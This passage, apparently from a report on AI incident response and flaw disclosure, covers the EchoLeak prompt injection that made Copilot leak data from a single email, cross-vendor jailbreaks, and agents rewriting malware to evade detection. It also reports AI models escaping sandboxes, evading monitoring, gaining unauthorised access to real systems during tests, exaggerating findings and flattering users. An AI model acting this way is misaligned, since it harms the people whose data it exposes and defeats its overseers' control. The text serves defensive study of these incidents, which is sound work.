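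But private sharing helps only the organisations included in it. Anthropic could warn the 30 or so targets in its own records. It could not know whether the group had attacked others without Claude, and a company outside the sharing agreements had no way to check whether it had been attacked. The critics therefore have the stronger argument here, at least for indicators that were months old by November. The US plan for an AI information sharing centre is partly meant to include more organisations in this kind of sharing.

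Anthropic has since published more. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes a section of indicators for a Russian espionage group. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and when one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Indicators taken from the old version would soon have been out of date, which is a reason to expect such indicators to be less useful in future.

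### What the analysts watch

An ordinary SOC watches network traffic, logins, file changes and the programs running on each machine. None of these would have shown that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. In *Incident response for AI*, Microsoft says its responders look instead for signals such as unusual patterns in a model's output, a jump in user complaints and unexpected behaviour after an update. It adds that many organisations do not yet collect these signals and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. OpenAI first heard about GPT-4o's sycophancy this way in April 2025.

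Usage patterns are the easiest signal to collect, because the developer can count requests without reading them. Anthropic learned a good deal about the GTG-1002 hackers this way. Their requests came too fast for a person typing. They also fed in far more data than they got back as text, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen files. But the hackers claimed to be a legitimate security firm testing a client's network, and such a firm could produce similar counts, so somebody eventually had to look at the content.

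Patterns can also implicate the wrong party. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who stole the key one company's software used to access an AI service, then used it to carry out further attacks for about three weeks. To anyone monitoring accounts, the attacks would have appeared to come from the company, and blocking the account would have cut off the company as well as the criminals.

Developers mostly use classifiers to read what users write and what the model answers. These are smaller models trained to recognise particular kinds of text, such as instructions for making a weapon. The analyst gets an alert with the classifier's confidence score. Microsoft also watches for shifts in those scores across all conversations, since a general drift can reveal a new way of tricking the model or a fault in it before any single conversation looks alarming.

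With agents, the analyst also has to follow actions, such as the programs an agent runs, the websites it contacts and the files it changes. Records of these actions resemble ordinary security logs, so SOC staff should find them more familiar than conversations. An agent can take hundreds of steps on one request, so its records are also much longer than a chatbot's answer, which may be a few paragraphs.

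After detecting an incident, Microsoft responds in three stages. In the first hour, staff try to reduce the harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases, which can run into the thousands, and extend the blocks to cover them. They then correct the classifier or the model itself, which takes longer. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs useful while it works on a lasting fix, but ineffective in the long run because attackers rephrase. It keeps monitoring after each stage because passing one test does not prove that a fix has worked.

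### Privacy and short records

Developers promise many users that they will log little, delete the logs soon and remove names from what they keep. Microsoft says these practices are good for privacy but make it harder for its investigators to establish later what a user saw, which data the model accessed or how an attacker manipulated it. It advises companies to decide how to balance privacy against the needs of investigators before an incident occurs.

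GTG-1002 shows why a compromise on data retention is difficult. Each of the hackers' tasks looked innocent, so a classifier that judged one conversation and then discarded it would probably have found nothing. Anthropic had to connect many requests from the same users over time to detect the campaign. If a developer deletes everything after a week, a patient attacker can spread the work over a month, a tactic that O'Brien and colleagues already knew from ordinary hacking. A developer that removes users' identities may still see that somebody is attacking a bank but be unable to tell which account to close.

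There are several partial solutions. A developer can delete the text of conversations quickly but keep the counts and times of requests for longer. It can also keep the full text only when a classifier has raised an alert. This protects most users, but it loses the text of conversations in which the classifier missed the problem, which investigators need most. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that encryption could let a company check text for danger without exposing the rest of it, but did not explain how this would work for a large chatbot.

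The conflict between investigating incidents and protecting users' privacy is sharpest when the model malfunctions, because an investigation would expose what users wrote even though they did nothing wrong, such as a person who told a chatbot about hearing voices. Few people would object to an analyst reading the requests of an account holder who attacks a bank, since he has broken the terms of service.

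In June 2026 Microsoft published a guide to help investigators use records to reconstruct events in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, and in its Azure AI services. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that customers' security teams were already investigating prompt injections and unexpected access to data in these products. Good instructions can help these teams find records, but only if the customer has kept them.

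A developer's own tests raise no such conflict, because there are no users to protect. In July 2026, after learning of an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic searched the stored records of its past cybersecurity evaluations. It found that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, which nobody at the company had noticed at the time. A developer could search old customer conversations in the same way only as far back as it had chosen to keep them.

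### Tens of thousands of events

Better monitoring produces more alerts for people to deal with. Suppose that a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve serious misuse. Its classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the rest. Even this excellent classifier raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Analysts who see too many false alarms start to assume that the next one is false too, and many leave the job exhausted. O'Brien and colleagues, who warned of this problem in 2023, suggested grading the alerts, with a low threshold for mild automatic measures such as filtering and a high one for waking people up or shutting the model down.

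*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had bypassed safeguards, tried to evade monitoring or escaped from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them. The total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

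This figure combines released models with models under test, and Mills gives no split between them. In some of the tests, the companies deliberately provoked bad behaviour. The figure counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the events are not known to have harmed anyone. Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of experiments, where Anthropic had made the task impossible to complete in any other way. Even at that rate, 20,000 attempts would take more than 1.3 million runs.

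The figure is better evidence of how much work the investigators face. If an analyst needed half an hour for each of 20,000 events, the review would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's working time. Half an hour would also be optimistic for an agent that has taken hundreds of steps. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI's review had been slower than the company wanted. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes him as saying this was partly because the company needed to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

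Developers have little choice but to use AI to sort alerts. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 evidence, and Microsoft uses AI to examine more output than any human team could read. But Anthropic's investigation also found that Claude had often exaggerated its findings to the hackers who were using it, reporting passwords that did not work and secrets that were already public. Responders who use a model to sort alerts should expect similar errors and check a sample by hand.

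Microsoft warns that staff who handle AI safety incidents may see violent or exploitative material for days or weeks, which affects their judgement as well as their health. It recommends planned breaks, proper handovers and methods borrowed from content moderators. Firewall logs are rarely upsetting, so few SOC analysts have had to prepare for this.

### Models the developer cannot reach

O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models that a developer offers through its own service or another controlled channel. Every correction in the table depends on that control. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot see the conversations, block users or withdraw the model. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Theft of the weights has the same effect. In one of the paper's invented cases, attackers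 use one company's leaked weights to get past the filters of a second company's better model. The second company withdraws its model altogether, although it did nothing to cause the leak.

Even a developer with full control over its own model sees only part of an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that it could observe only GTG-1002's use of Claude. If a developer closes a hacker's account, the hacker can move to another developer's model or run one on his own machines. Developers' reports of misuse therefore cover only attackers who used a monitored service. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd that Chinese state hackers chose Claude when they could have stayed hidden by building a private tool. She suspected that they wanted to be seen.

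Downloadable models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so correcting a closed model has some value even against determined attackers. A report summarised by Microsoft in 2026 put the gap at about seven months for orchestrating cyberattacks. If that estimate holds, a developer that blocks a dangerous use today gives defenders about half a year to prepare before attackers can get a similar ability from a model that nobody can withdraw.

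O'Brien and colleagues proposed cloud companies as a second line of defence. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, and most operators rent it. A cloud company could verify the identity of anyone renting, say, more than 1,000 chips for three months. It could also help the police trace a harmful model to a customer, and switch the model off. This would work best against large operations, because a cloud company cannot see a smaller model running on someone's own hardware. Even with its own customers, the company knows how many hours of computing it has sold but not necessarily what their models are doing.

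Many users of downloadable models are ordinary businesses that are not trying to hide. A hospital might run one on its own servers so that patients' records never leave the building. The developer then has no logs to read and cannot correct the model, so monitoring and correction both fall to the hospital's SOC, whose analysts could disconnect Alder's server but could not repair it. Here the hospital has the weights on its own machines, so it can retrain or replace the model if it employs someone with the skills to do so.

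## Product security teams and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it had fixed a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that could let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email. The researchers who found the flaw named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attack used prompt injection. Copilot could follow instructions hidden in an incoming email and send the attacker confidential material without the user clicking anything. Customers were already using Copilot, so the case went to Microsoft's PSIRT, the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC).

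### From the report to the advisory

Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to the MSRC. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. The repair took five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. FIRST had already identified this weakness in many PSIRTs, whose staff depend on engineers they don't manage.

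GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public database, shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published the record on 11 June, the day Aim released its research. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Customers did not have to install a fix because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. The company told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no known exploitation.

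The PSIRT model suited this case well. Aim could demonstrate an attack in which a stranger obtained data meant only for employees, and nobody disputed that this was a breach. Microsoft owned the product, could change it for every customer at once, and could stop the attack without changing the model. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, describes a chain of three vulnerabilities that combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws. Such an attack fails if engineers break one link, and they could patch the web flaws in the usual way.

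The embargo held, but it left customers using a vulnerable product for months. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. However, Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore emails from outside. If that setting works, a customer who heard about the flaw in January could have accepted a less useful assistant in exchange for safety. But a public warning would also have shown criminals where to look. With no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaw, silence was probably the better choice, though the argument for it weakens with every month a repair takes.

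Microsoft's repair did not remove the underlying weakness. Gruss told Goldman that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a lasting solution needs either a new design or extra controls around each agent. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, had seen similar leaks in a dozen products. He expects them wherever a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write and can send data out. A vendor's PSIRT cannot repair other vendors' products, so a coordinating CERT should handle the problem across vendors.

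A year later, Copilot had another flaw that could leak data. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes SearchLeak, in which a single click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed a user's emails and files. Researchers at Varonis, a security company, built the attack from three separate bugs.

### Which reports the vendors accept

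EchoLeak was clearly a vulnerability. With many other reports about AI models, the vendor first has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability, a safety flaw or just a bad answer. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for deciding this.

| Company | Security flaws | Safety flaws | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Severity depends mainly on the effect | Harmful content is in or out of scope, with no severity rating | Judged by the content they produce |
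| Google | Rewarded, including injections that leak or misuse a victim's data | No reward; users report them through the product | No reward |
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for agents that cause harm | Outside the public programmes; a private one pays for some |
| Anthropic | Bug bounty, open to the public since May 2026 | Separate programme for model safety | Rewarded if "universal" |

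A bug bounty is a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Microsoft has gone furthest in grading such flaws. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a special scale for AI, and Microsoft has since added rules on content. Under the scale, a prompt injection that steals another user's data is Critical if the victim does nothing and Important if the victim has to click. Microsoft does not treat extracting a product's system prompt as a vulnerability. Its bounty rules have also typically excluded injections that affect only the person who typed them.

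Google draws nearly the same line. SecurityWeek reported that the AI reward programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, but Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* lists two that would qualify, one that unlocks a victim's smart lock and another that emails a summary of the victim's messages to the attacker. Google pays up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data and a base maximum of $20,000 for harmful actions in its main products.

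At OpenAI, an injection like EchoLeak would count as a safety problem. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for harm that does not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme covers hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time. Staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one should still reach the right team.

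None of the four companies pays for jailbreaks in general. OpenAI's example of a jailbreak it does not pay for is a user getting a model to be rude or to repeat something that any search engine would find. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly excluded harm that people could already do with other tools. Microsoft looks at what the jailbreak produces, so instructions for a chemical weapon are in scope if Microsoft finds that they contain information the public cannot readily get.

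Two of the companies do pay for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that repeatedly get past the safeguards, whatever the question. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards those that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attempts. OpenAI's private *Bio Bug Bounty* offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biological safety tests.

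These programmes suggest that companies will treat a jailbreak much like a vulnerability once they have defined what counts as a failure. Anthropic can identify the filter that should have stopped the answer, and a team is responsible for that filter. OpenAI can rerun the same tests after a fix. With most jailbreaks, it is unclear what failed or how to fix it.

### Narrow and broad definitions

PSIRT staff need to know which team owns a problem and how to test the repair. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a practitioner's essay, explains why many AI reports provide neither. A typical AI feature has no precise specification beyond responding helpfully, so a researcher who gets an unhelpful answer may have found something the model has always done. The researcher may be unable to reproduce the behaviour, and the company may be unable to change it. This is the main argument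 for a narrow definition of an AI vulnerability, and the growing number of reports strengthens it. The essay cites 2025 figures from the bug bounty company HackerOne, in which valid AI vulnerability reports rose by 210 per cent and prompt injection findings by 540 per cent. If companies paid bounties for every rude answer, analysts would have less time to find flaws like EchoLeak.

People who favour a broad definition start from the harm. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice suffers the same injury whether a hacker planted the advice or the model made it up. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe a related view among security researchers that a flaw should be judged by its outcome. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker sent it to a database or a language model. That argument easily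 covers EchoLeak, but vendors have mostly declined to extend the definition to harm that breaches no security property.

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no channel for reports. Only 48 explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Prompt injection was in scope in 71 per cent of cases, harmful output in 45 per cent, jailbreaking in 27 per cent and hallucination in 17 per cent. Those percentages presumably refer only to policies that addressed each issue, because 71 per cent of all 264 vendors would be far more than the 48 that mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

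They also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that most incidents concerned content safety. This is the type of failure that the vendors' policies cover least well. The comparison is limited because the database depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, who can see an offensive answer but may never learn of a data leak.

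GPT-4o praised a tester who pretended to have an eating disorder. Under current rules, Microsoft lists content that encourages self-harm among the issues it may investigate, but it would give a report of this behaviour no severity rating. Google would direct the user to the feedback button in the product. OpenAI might consider the report case by case if it showed a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition would be hard to meet, because the flattery came from several training changes acting together and OpenAI ended up replacing the whole model. A fault that affects a whole model could fail this condition because it is so hard to repair.

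The narrow definition makes sense for deciding which flaws get a CVE number, an embargo and a bounty, but it is a poor way to decide which reports a company reads. A vendor can accept every credible report of harm at one address and pass it to whichever team can act, as OpenAI's two bounty teams already do within their own limits. The bigger gap is in ranking those reports. Microsoft's analysts can rank two data leaks against each other, but they have no published rating for deciding whether content that encourages self-harm should come before either. The lack of a common scale also mattered in June 2026, when people disagreed about how severe the problem with Claude Fable 5 was.

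### CVE numbers for a service nobody installs

A CVE number traditionally helped customers find the right patch. Customers of a hosted model have no patch to install, and for years the CVE rules reflected this. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) quotes a 2019 rule that allowed a number for a cloud flaw only if customers or others had to act, so EchoLeak would not have qualified.

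The CVE programme later changed the rule. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that issuers should now assign a CVE number to a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier has to act or assess the risk. Microsoft decided to number all critical flaws in its cloud services and to tag those that need no action, so that customers can filter them out. EchoLeak's record has this tag. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, the advisory for SearchLeak, lists transparency as the number's only purpose.

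There is a good case for giving serious flaws in hosted products CVE numbers, even though customers have no patch to install and some will reasonably see the numbers as clutter. A hospital deciding whether to let Copilot read patients' letters should know that it has leaked before, and how often. Without a public record, the hospital would have to rely on the vendor or the press for that history.

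The record is less useful for identifying what was vulnerable. Alder's advisory would list the affected versions of its server, and customers could check their copies against it. GCVE shows only a dash in the field for the affected version of Copilot. Microsoft's customers could not have used a version number anyway, because the behaviour of a hosted assistant depends on the model, the system prompt, the filters and the documents it can search. The operator can change any of these without announcing a new version, as OpenAI did when it rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night.

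A deeper problem, according to *Mind the Gap* by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, is that a CVE number normally identifies one flaw in one product, whereas many weaknesses in AI systems are not specific to one model. The same type of manipulated input may work on any model that accepts such input. Outsiders often cannot verify a report because the developer keeps the model and its data secret. It can also be unclear who is responsible for a flaw. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft's repair protected Copilot's users but not the assistants other companies had built on the same model.

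They conclude that any attempt to adapt the existing reporting systems to AI security is "doomed to fail" and propose an independent body to oversee a new one. EchoLeak is evidence against a claim this strong, because the ordinary process produced a private report, a fix and a public record. Their objections apply better to weaknesses in a model itself, which several products may share.

### Scoring a failure that happens sometimes

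Severity scores vary even when everyone agrees on the facts. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, but the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, gave it 7.5. According to the records in GCVE, Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affected the integrity of data, while NIST's analysts judged that it did neither. NIST's settings were identical to those for Alder's file server, which also scored 7.5. To score a flaw with CVSS, an analyst has to know where one component ends and the next begins, which is hard to determine for an assistant that reads email, documents and chat together.

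SearchLeak received three different severity ratings. Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium), and the national database gave it 7.5 (high). The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale. Microsoft's AI classification would suggest Important, because the victim had to click once, but the company treats that classification as guidance and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. The ratings therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but a customer who sorts repairs by severity would struggle to use them.

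CVSS also has no good way to represent a failure that happens only sometimes. The nearest setting is attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Changing this setting from low to high would reduce the score of Alder's flaw from 7.5 to 5.9. If a prompt injection works once in 100 attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 emails has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, yet an analyst might well rate the attack's complexity as high. CISA judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak, so extra attempts would have taken them little effort.

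A malfunction that involves no attack can get a CVSS score of zero, because a reply that encourages starvation leaks no data, alters no files and leaves the service running. *Beyond CVSS*, from Intigriti, another company that runs bounties, recommends keeping CVSS for many AI security findings and scoring safety findings by their outcome for the particular customer. A useful safety score would need to cover at least how serious the harm is, how often the model fails and how many people are exposed. The vendor would have to do part of the scoring, because it usually knows how many people are exposed and the person who reports the flaw does not.

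### When a model counts as fixed

A PSIRT closes a case when the failure no longer occurs. One test may be enough to confirm this for Alder's server, but for a model, engineers can only estimate how often the failure still occurs.

As an illustration, suppose a health chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose, and its developer retrains it. Engineers then ask 299 suitable questions and get no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.05, so they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But the test cannot rule out a rate just below 1 per cent, which would mean nearly 10,000 dangerous answers a day if people asked a million such questions daily.

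| Trials without a failure | Rate excluded with 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| About 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| About 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| About 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Each further tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many trials. If a doctor needed one minute to check each answer, checking the last row would take 5,000 hours. Another model could check the answers faster, but it would miss some failures, so a run with no recorded failures would be weaker evidence than it appears. Engineers who plan to tolerate one failure also need more trials to exclude a rate of 1 per cent, 473 instead of 299.

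The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. If engineers ask one question 299 times, they learn about that question and very little about the others. The assumption fails for attacks, because an attacker keeps rewriting inputs until one works rather than choosing them at random. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack evaded Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. Even 300,000 clean trials with known attacks would not show how a model responds to a new one.

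OpenAI's rule that an injection must work at least half the time is a reasonable way to limit the number of reports, but it would be a dangerous standard for closing a case. Suppose engineers reduce an attack's success rate from 60 per cent to 40. The attack would no longer meet the threshold for reporting, but an attacker who tried it on 1,000 people would still succeed with about 400.

For these reasons, "fixed" should mean different things for a product's code and its model. If engineers block a route through which data can leave, they can test the block directly and consider that flaw closed until the code changes. For a claim about the model's behaviour, the developer should report which version it tested, which questions it used, how many times it ran them, and what failure rate the results rule out. The claim also needs an expiry date, because a new model or system prompt can bring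 the failure back. The developer should repeat the test after each change and decide beforehand what failure rate in real use would reopen the case.

Even a very low failure rate may be too high when a single failure would be serious. If an assistant is about to send a patient's file to an unknown address, ordinary software should block it, because such software does not depend on how the model interprets an email.

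## Carnegie Mellon's AI response team and shared flaw reporting

Microsoft's security team could repair Copilot but not other companies' assistants with the same weakness. In ordinary software, a coordinating CERT handles flaws that affect several vendors, as CERT/CC did with the library that Alder and eleven other vendors used. In November 2023, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, announced a similar team for AI, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT).

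### What AISIRT does

The idea for AISIRT dates from the summer of 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, people at the institute saw an urgent need for a body that would work out how to respond to AI incidents and coordinate the response. AISIRT therefore does research as well as casework. Carnegie Mellon University gave it a remit that ranges from commercial and lifestyle services to defence, with critical infrastructure as the priority.

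AISIRT deals with attacks. The Software Engineering Institute's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), a podcast with the team's leader, Lauren McIlvenny, lists these as ordinary cyberattacks, attacks on a model's learning or judgement, and combinations of the two. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would probably have fallen outside the team's remit because no attacker caused it.

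Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* names the US Defense and Homeland Security departments as sponsors. The institute leads the team and draws on security and machine learning specialists from across the university. It gave no staff numbers when it announced AISIRT. Greg Touhill, director of the institute's CERT division, told Federal News Network that CERT/CC had already received many incident reports, including attacks on algorithms and the supply of data.

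CERT/CC also had some experience with flaws that did not fit its usual procedures well. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) cites a CERT/CC notice warning that an attacker can push classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard technique, into any wrong answer. No single vendor could patch this flaw, because it affects a whole method of training. In another case, researchers found a way past a malware detector made by Cylance. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, report that CERT/CC published a notice about the flaw but that it never received a CVE number. They knew of only two CVE numbers for machine learning flaws at the time.

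McIlvenny's main lesson in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* is that people who find a flaw usually tell one company and don't check whether other vendors' products share it. She also thinks AI researchers should learn security procedures and adapt them where necessary, as happened earlier with industrial control systems and cloud computing.

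By July 2026 AISIRT was working through CERT/CC's ordinary channels. Reports arrive in VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for coordinating cases, where experts from both teams review them. If a report warrants it, they contact the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build a model into their own products). They can also issue a CVE number and publish a notice.

### One notice about eight chatbots

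In January 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a notice about a jailbreak of a single product. Three months later it had a harder case, in which two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on many companies' chatbots. The first jailbreak affected eight products, and the second affected seven of those eight.

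The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (25 April 2025) includes the date the center notified each vendor.

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement of 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
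| Microsoft | Not listed | – | None |

In its notice, CERT/CC named Microsoft's Copilot among the affected products but did not list Microsoft as a vendor. It wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but it published only DeepSeek's statement and marked the other six listed vendors as not having sent one. Some may have answered in confidence. Customers cannot tell from the notice which chatbots had become safer.

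In its reply, DeepSeek disputed the classification, calling the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its safeguards. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same notice lists DeepSeek among the products the jailbreak worked on.

The error is worse in the machine-readable version of the notice, which the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) publishes in a standard format for customers' security software. CERT/CC uses only two statuses in these files, "affected" and "not affected", so the six vendors with an unknown status are left out. The only product left is DeepSeek's, marked as not affected. A hospital that relied on such software would conclude that the notice did not concern it, whichever of the eight chatbots it used.

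CERT/CC has less trouble with flaws in the software around models. In the same months it published notices on PandasAI, a tool for querying data in plain language, and PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. It could state that the PyTorch Lightning flaw affected version 2.4.0 and earlier, so customers knew exactly what to replace.

The coordination in the jailbreak case still helped. CERT/CC reached at least seven companies in about a month, and the public learned that the weakness was industry-wide. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought that their spread across so many services raised the risk. It could not make the companies respond, however. Alder and the eleven other vendors had agreed on a date and each shipped a fix, but in the jailbreak case X had 17 days and readers never learned what most of the companies did.

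### A panel for disputed flaws

When a vendor rejects a report about ordinary software, the reporter can publish it and hope that public pressure works. Cattell and Ghosh expected this to work poorly for AI. Many complaints concern bias or political speech, and an outsider can make a fair model look biased by cherry-picking examples. A vendor can also dismiss a real fault as part of the normal error rate when nobody else has the data to check.

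They proposed a procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure, which relies on the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. In the card, the developer would state the system's intent (what it is supposed to do), with measurable targets where possible. The developer would also state its scope, which excludes known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. A flaw is then any behaviour that contradicts the developer's card, so no universal definition of a vulnerability is needed. For example, if the developer of an image generator promises in the card that its pictures are safe for children, a violent picture is a flaw.

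A report would go through these steps:

1. The reporter submits the inputs, the outputs they produced and an argument that these violate the card.
2. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and contrary to the intent. It may ask for more data or reject the report as statistically unsound.
3. The reporter can appeal against a rejection to an independent panel. The panel may ask for the vendor's own data and examine it in confidence.

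If the panel upholds the report, the flaw is officially recognized and the vendor is supposed to start work on it. Software would keep the examples and rerun them periodically to check whether the flaw had returned.

Cattell and Ghosh argue that a single error was enough to justify a report when Google's image software labelled a Black person as a gorilla. Other errors, such as a spam filter missing one email, are expected and matter only in bulk.

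The procedure's weak point is that the developer writes the card, so a company that promises little has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and Ghosh contrast the long card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's base model, and want standards for what a card must contain. The procedure suits the GPT-4o case better, because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and a user could have pointed to a promise the company had broken. A panel would have been too slow to help that week, but it could have reviewed the flattery that remained after the rollback.

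*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, is a later version of the proposal and appeared at an academic conference. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a trial at DEF CON 32, the 2024 edition of a large hackers' convention, in which testers received cards with intent and scope, wrote statistically valid reports and took disputes to a panel. The researchers say the trial proved the idea feasible. Ghosh co-wrote both papers, so he was partly assessing his own proposal. An organised exercise also cannot show whether a company would accept a ruling against a product it sells.

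### Protection for researchers and a coordinating centre

In March 2025, 34 authors, including McIlvenny, published a broader plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises it. The group was particularly worried about transferable flaws, which are flaws in one system that are often present in similar ones. CERT/CC's notice on the eight chatbots, published the following month, gives a good example.

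The plan includes a standard report form, on which the researcher gives the system, the time, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's output, the researcher should also state how often it appears across relevant prompts, so that the developer can estimate how many attempts it will take to reproduce the flaw.

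Legal risk makes many researchers hesitate to test a model at all. Companies' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a careful test can involve both. The group drafted a safe harbour for companies to adopt, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's published rules for testing.

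Cattell and Ghosh describe US security researchers' long struggle for a similar safe harbour from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The US Copyright Office has granted some exemptions for security research, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues call them limited. A company's promise is useful but binds only that company, not prosecutors. Someone who tested Copilot in 2025 might also have needed a promise from OpenAI, which made the model inside it. A company can also withdraw permission, which gives it some power over researchers whose findings it dislikes.

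The plan's last part is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who might have to act, including data suppliers, developers, model-hosting websites, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn later. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to keep the details confidential and rule on requests for more time. CERT/CC already does most of this for software, but the new centre would also accept reports of safety and trustworthiness problems.

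### FLARE-AI

After comparing 12 existing systems, several of the same people released FLARE-AI, a working version of the report form, on 1 July 2026. It is a free website with open-source code.

| Operator | Systems compared |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic's security form, Google's AI reward programme, OpenAI's form for harmful content and its security form |
| Security bodies and bounty platforms | CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE's ATLAS, Mozilla's 0DIN |
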